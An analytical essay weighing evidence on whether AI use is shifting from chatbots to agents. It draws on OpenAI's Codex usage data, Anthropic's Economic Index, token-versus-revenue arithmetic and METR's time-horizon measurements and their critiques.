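Axios had reported that people who aren't developers were the fastest-growing group of Codex users, but that didn't show how large the group was. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the group had grown 137-fold among individuals and 189-fold in organisations since August 2025. These multiples are so large mostly because few non-developers used Codex, a programmers' tool, in its first months. The count of about a million knowledge workers is more informative. It is large for a product so new to office work, but very small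 compared with the number of people who use chatbots.

People also gave Codex bigger jobs. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual users sent at least one request that would have taken an experienced person eight hours, and by May 2026 the figure was 25.6%. A language model estimated those times for a sample of 0.1% of individual users, and OpenAI advises treating them as directional. The percentage can also rise just because people send more requests. If one request in a hundred is that large, someone who sends ten requests has about a 10% chance of sending at least one, and someone who sends thirty has about a 26% chance. Requests count whether or not Codex completed them.

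The move from chat to agents is nearly complete inside OpenAI. The average engineer had moved most of their use to Codex by December 2025, and the legal, finance and recruiting departments followed around April. In those later departments, Codex's share of the text rose from roughly 20% to 75% within a month. On 11 June, the median employee had Codex running for two and a half hours. An employee at the 99th percentile had recently been running about 71 hours of agent work a day, which requires at least three agents running at once.

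That shows how quickly an office can switch in favorable conditions. OpenAI's staff have no usage limits, know the models well and had training sessions on Codex. A company that caps its AI bills would probably move more slowly.

The Next Web objected that every statistic in the study comes from OpenAI, which profits from the product it is measuring. The universities' involvement does little to answer that objection, since all six authors also list OpenAI as an affiliation and two of the professors worked on the study as paid OpenAI contractors. A better reason to trust the figures is that some of them weaken the case for a shift to agents. OpenAI had no motive to invent the finding that under 1% of individuals used Codex, and its own summary of the study doesn't mention it.

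### What people ask Claude for

In the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) wrote that sessions increasingly consisted of long agentic tasks. A year earlier, most had been conversations. But explanations were still the most common output in chat and Cowork, at 17%, ahead of documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Anthropic also reports that 93% of these conversations produced an "artifact", a term that covers explanations in a chat window as well as finished work such as documents and reports.

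People use Claude differently at work and in their personal lives. Work conversations most often produced a document or report (20%), and only 9% produced an explanation. Among personal conversations, 47% produced an explanation or a recommendation and 6% a document. Personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and nearly half at weekends, so much of what people do with Claude isn't office work they could hand over to an agent.

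People delegate more when they use a product designed for it. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, and a single prompt in Claude Code. Claude Code users run Opus far more often, but even when Anthropic compared only sessions on Sonnet models, people left more to Claude's judgment in Claude Code, by 0.26 points on a five-point scale.

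Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. This counts against the idea that a launch like Sonnet 5's could turn chatbot users into agent users, because most free users got a new model behind the same chat window. But people who choose Claude Code may already be more willing to delegate, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to the product itself.

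Conversation wasn't clearly declining inside the chat app either. The March edition of the index, by Anthropic (2026), found that collaborative use, in which the person and the model work on something together, had risen slightly. PPC Land reports that it made up 53% of conversations in Claude's chat app in February, compared with 52% in November 2025. One point is too small a change to call a trend, but the press's account suggests that the share should have fallen. Perhaps the people keenest to delegate had moved to tools such as Claude Code, whose users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to a separate study by Anthropic.

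Much of what people want from AI may also involve no task to finish. Anthropic found that at weekends, conversations in chat and Cowork moved away from work such as slide decks and business letters, towards emotional support, medical questions and investment advice. Someone who asks how to make up after a quarrel wants an answer, and probably doesn't want an agent to contact the other person.

These figures all predate Sonnet 5, so they can't show whether free users behaved differently once they had a more agentic model. In mid-November, Anthropic still listed the index as last updated on 26 June.

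### Tokens are not revenue

Evidence that customers spend more on agents than on chat would be stronger than any product launch, but neither company's usage research includes such evidence. Johnston and colleagues count tokens, and Anthropic's index describes what people do with Claude.

Estimates of agent revenue based on token counts can vary widely depending on the assumptions behind them. Suppose someone pays $20 a month for a plan that includes ChatGPT and Codex, and gets 16.5% of their text from Codex. Dividing the fee by tokens attributes $3.30 to agents. But if the person subscribed for Codex, the whole $20 could be attributed to agents, and if they would have paid for ChatGPT anyway, none of it could. Free users complicate the estimate further because they add to the token count without paying.

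The case for agents is stronger where customers pay by the token. If organisations paid the same price for every token, Codex would account for 63.3% of their spending on output. Its share of the whole bill would probably be larger, because agents often reread their context, which adds to input. In Cursor's coding tests, input made up nearly four fifths of the cost of running Sonnet 5. Agents therefore seem likely to bring in a large and growing share of revenue from businesses, though this is inferred from usage.

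Heavy use can also be an expense for the developer. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in November that top researchers at OpenAI were running up as much as $23,000 a day in computing bills for coding agents. This use adds to OpenAI's internal token counts without generating any sales.

### The same shift, announced every few weeks

Google's conference in May had prompted talk of the chatbot's decline before Sonnet 5 did. When Anthropic announced Fable 5 in June, Tom's Guide's *I pay $20 a month for ChatGPT* described it as a massive transition from chatbots to autonomous agents and suggested that the chatbot era might already be ending. On 25 June, Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reported that AI was moving from chat and web search to delegated work, and added that developers had been promising effective agents for years.

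The claim could still be true despite the repetition, because a change that takes two years can look new at every launch along the way. But the repetition means Sonnet 5's launch can't be used to date the change. OpenAI's data suggest that no launch could, because different groups switched at different times. OpenAI's engineers had switched by December 2025 and its lawyers by about April 2026. By June, outside organisations were getting most of their text from Codex, though most of their members hadn't used it. Individual users were still far from switching.

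AI developers also benefit from saying that the industry is moving to agents, because agents use more tokens. In Anthropic's June figures, a work conversation about building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median work conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many as the median. A customer who switches from explanations to apps therefore uses at least 15 times as many tokens per conversation.

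An incentive to promote agents doesn't explain why 17% of OpenAI's organisational users had tried one. Some may have felt pushed, since employers such as Amazon and Meta had rewarded staff for using AI, but that probably doesn't explain most of the growth.

More worryingly, the extra activity may achieve less than it seems to. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 software developers as they adopted successive kinds of AI tool. Autocomplete raised the number of code changes they recorded by 40%. The cumulative gain was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. But the increase in finished software was much smaller, and token counts don't measure it.

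### Agents inside the chat window

Chat and agents were also becoming less separate as products, which made the phrase "from chat to agents" less accurate. Google's Gemini app, which began as a chatbot, has a feature called Tasks that works in the background across Gmail, Drive, Calendar and Sheets. A related feature, Schedules, starts a job at a set time or when a condition is met. Google says Tasks make Gemini "a true AI agent rather than just a conversational tool". In November, the technology site Paktechstan reported that Gemini could now phone businesses for its users. Anthropic had begun merging Cowork into ordinary conversations in September.

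Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap. They count a user's message and everything the model does in response as one exchange. In the week before 11 June, 60.3% of exchanges in Codex used at least one outside tool, as did 21.9% of exchanges in ChatGPT. Some of the Codex exchanges without tools were plain conversation.

ChatGPT's 21.9% matters because far more people use ChatGPT than Codex. If Codex users are 1% of individuals, and tool-use rates are the same for individuals as for everyone else, a Codex user would have to start about 36 times as many exchanges as the average ChatGPT user for Codex to account for more tool use than ChatGPT (0.219 ÷ 0.00603). Most tool use by individuals may well have happened in ChatGPT. Much of it was probably simple, such as one web search before an answer, which few people would call an agent's work. Still, a study that counts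 every ChatGPT token as chat will miss any delegation that happens there.

Agents, in turn, depend on conversation. In Codex, the first message of a session is more than twice as likely as the fourth to contain a request for work that would take a person over an hour. People seem to assign the main task first and then discuss corrections.

Anthropic is among the companies that use agents most. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, agents there worked six interactive hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person to respond.

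Tom's Guide compared the chat window to a control panel, where people increasingly give AI tasks instead of asking how to do them. This comparison fits the evidence better than the article's suggestion that the chatbot era is ending. Amanda Caswell, who wrote the article, kept paying for ChatGPT and still thought an ordinary chat was the easiest way to do most tasks.

### How long a job agents can finish

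If agents were becoming able to do far more, people would have good reason to use them regardless of the marketing, and much of the case against the shift would be weaker. The best-known evidence on agents' abilities comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

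Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's figures on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks models can finish, measured by how long they take a person, doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year.

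A horizon of a working week doesn't mean that the model works for a week, and succeeding half the time isn't good enough for most unsupervised work. If errors build up over independent steps, as in the earlier estimates, the tasks a model completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time (ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32). By that rough rule, a horizon of a working week at 50% success is one to two working days at 80%.

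The estimates of how long tasks take people are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same applied to the new tasks, an estimate of one working week could mean anything from about two working days to more than two weeks. Even two days of work is far more than a chatbot user would expect from one answer.

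The more serious objection is that real work is messier than a test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google had published on their internal use of AI. According to Faisal's summary, the horizon on real work at an 80% success rate was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long.

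Those ratios probably exaggerate the difference. Naam had to convert scores from a different index into METR's hours, and critics replied that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. But another OpenAI figure supports the same conclusion. In Udinmwen's account of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents finished 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours on this kind of work, less than a tenth of the working week that models reach on METR's tasks. The agents also failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models).

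METR found a similar weakness on tasks that need judgment. It asked models to design tests for its own research, and its staff considered none of the tests good enough to use, according to Faisal. The best model, Opus 5.5, was rated "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. An earlier OpenAI report, from September, said the company's agents had reached the level of a research intern and could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

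Agents can do much more than they could a year ago, and a 46% success rate on jobs of several hours is useful to anyone who can check the results. The developers' turn to agents is therefore more than marketing. But this progress doesn't explain who uses agents. Johnston and colleagues argue that if adoption depended only on what a model can do, people with the same model would use it in similar ways. They think it also depends on access to the right files, what managers expect and whether someone is there to review the work. By June, the average lawyer at OpenAI was getting more than 85% of their AI text from Codex, compared with 1.9% for the average legal worker at the other organisations in the study.
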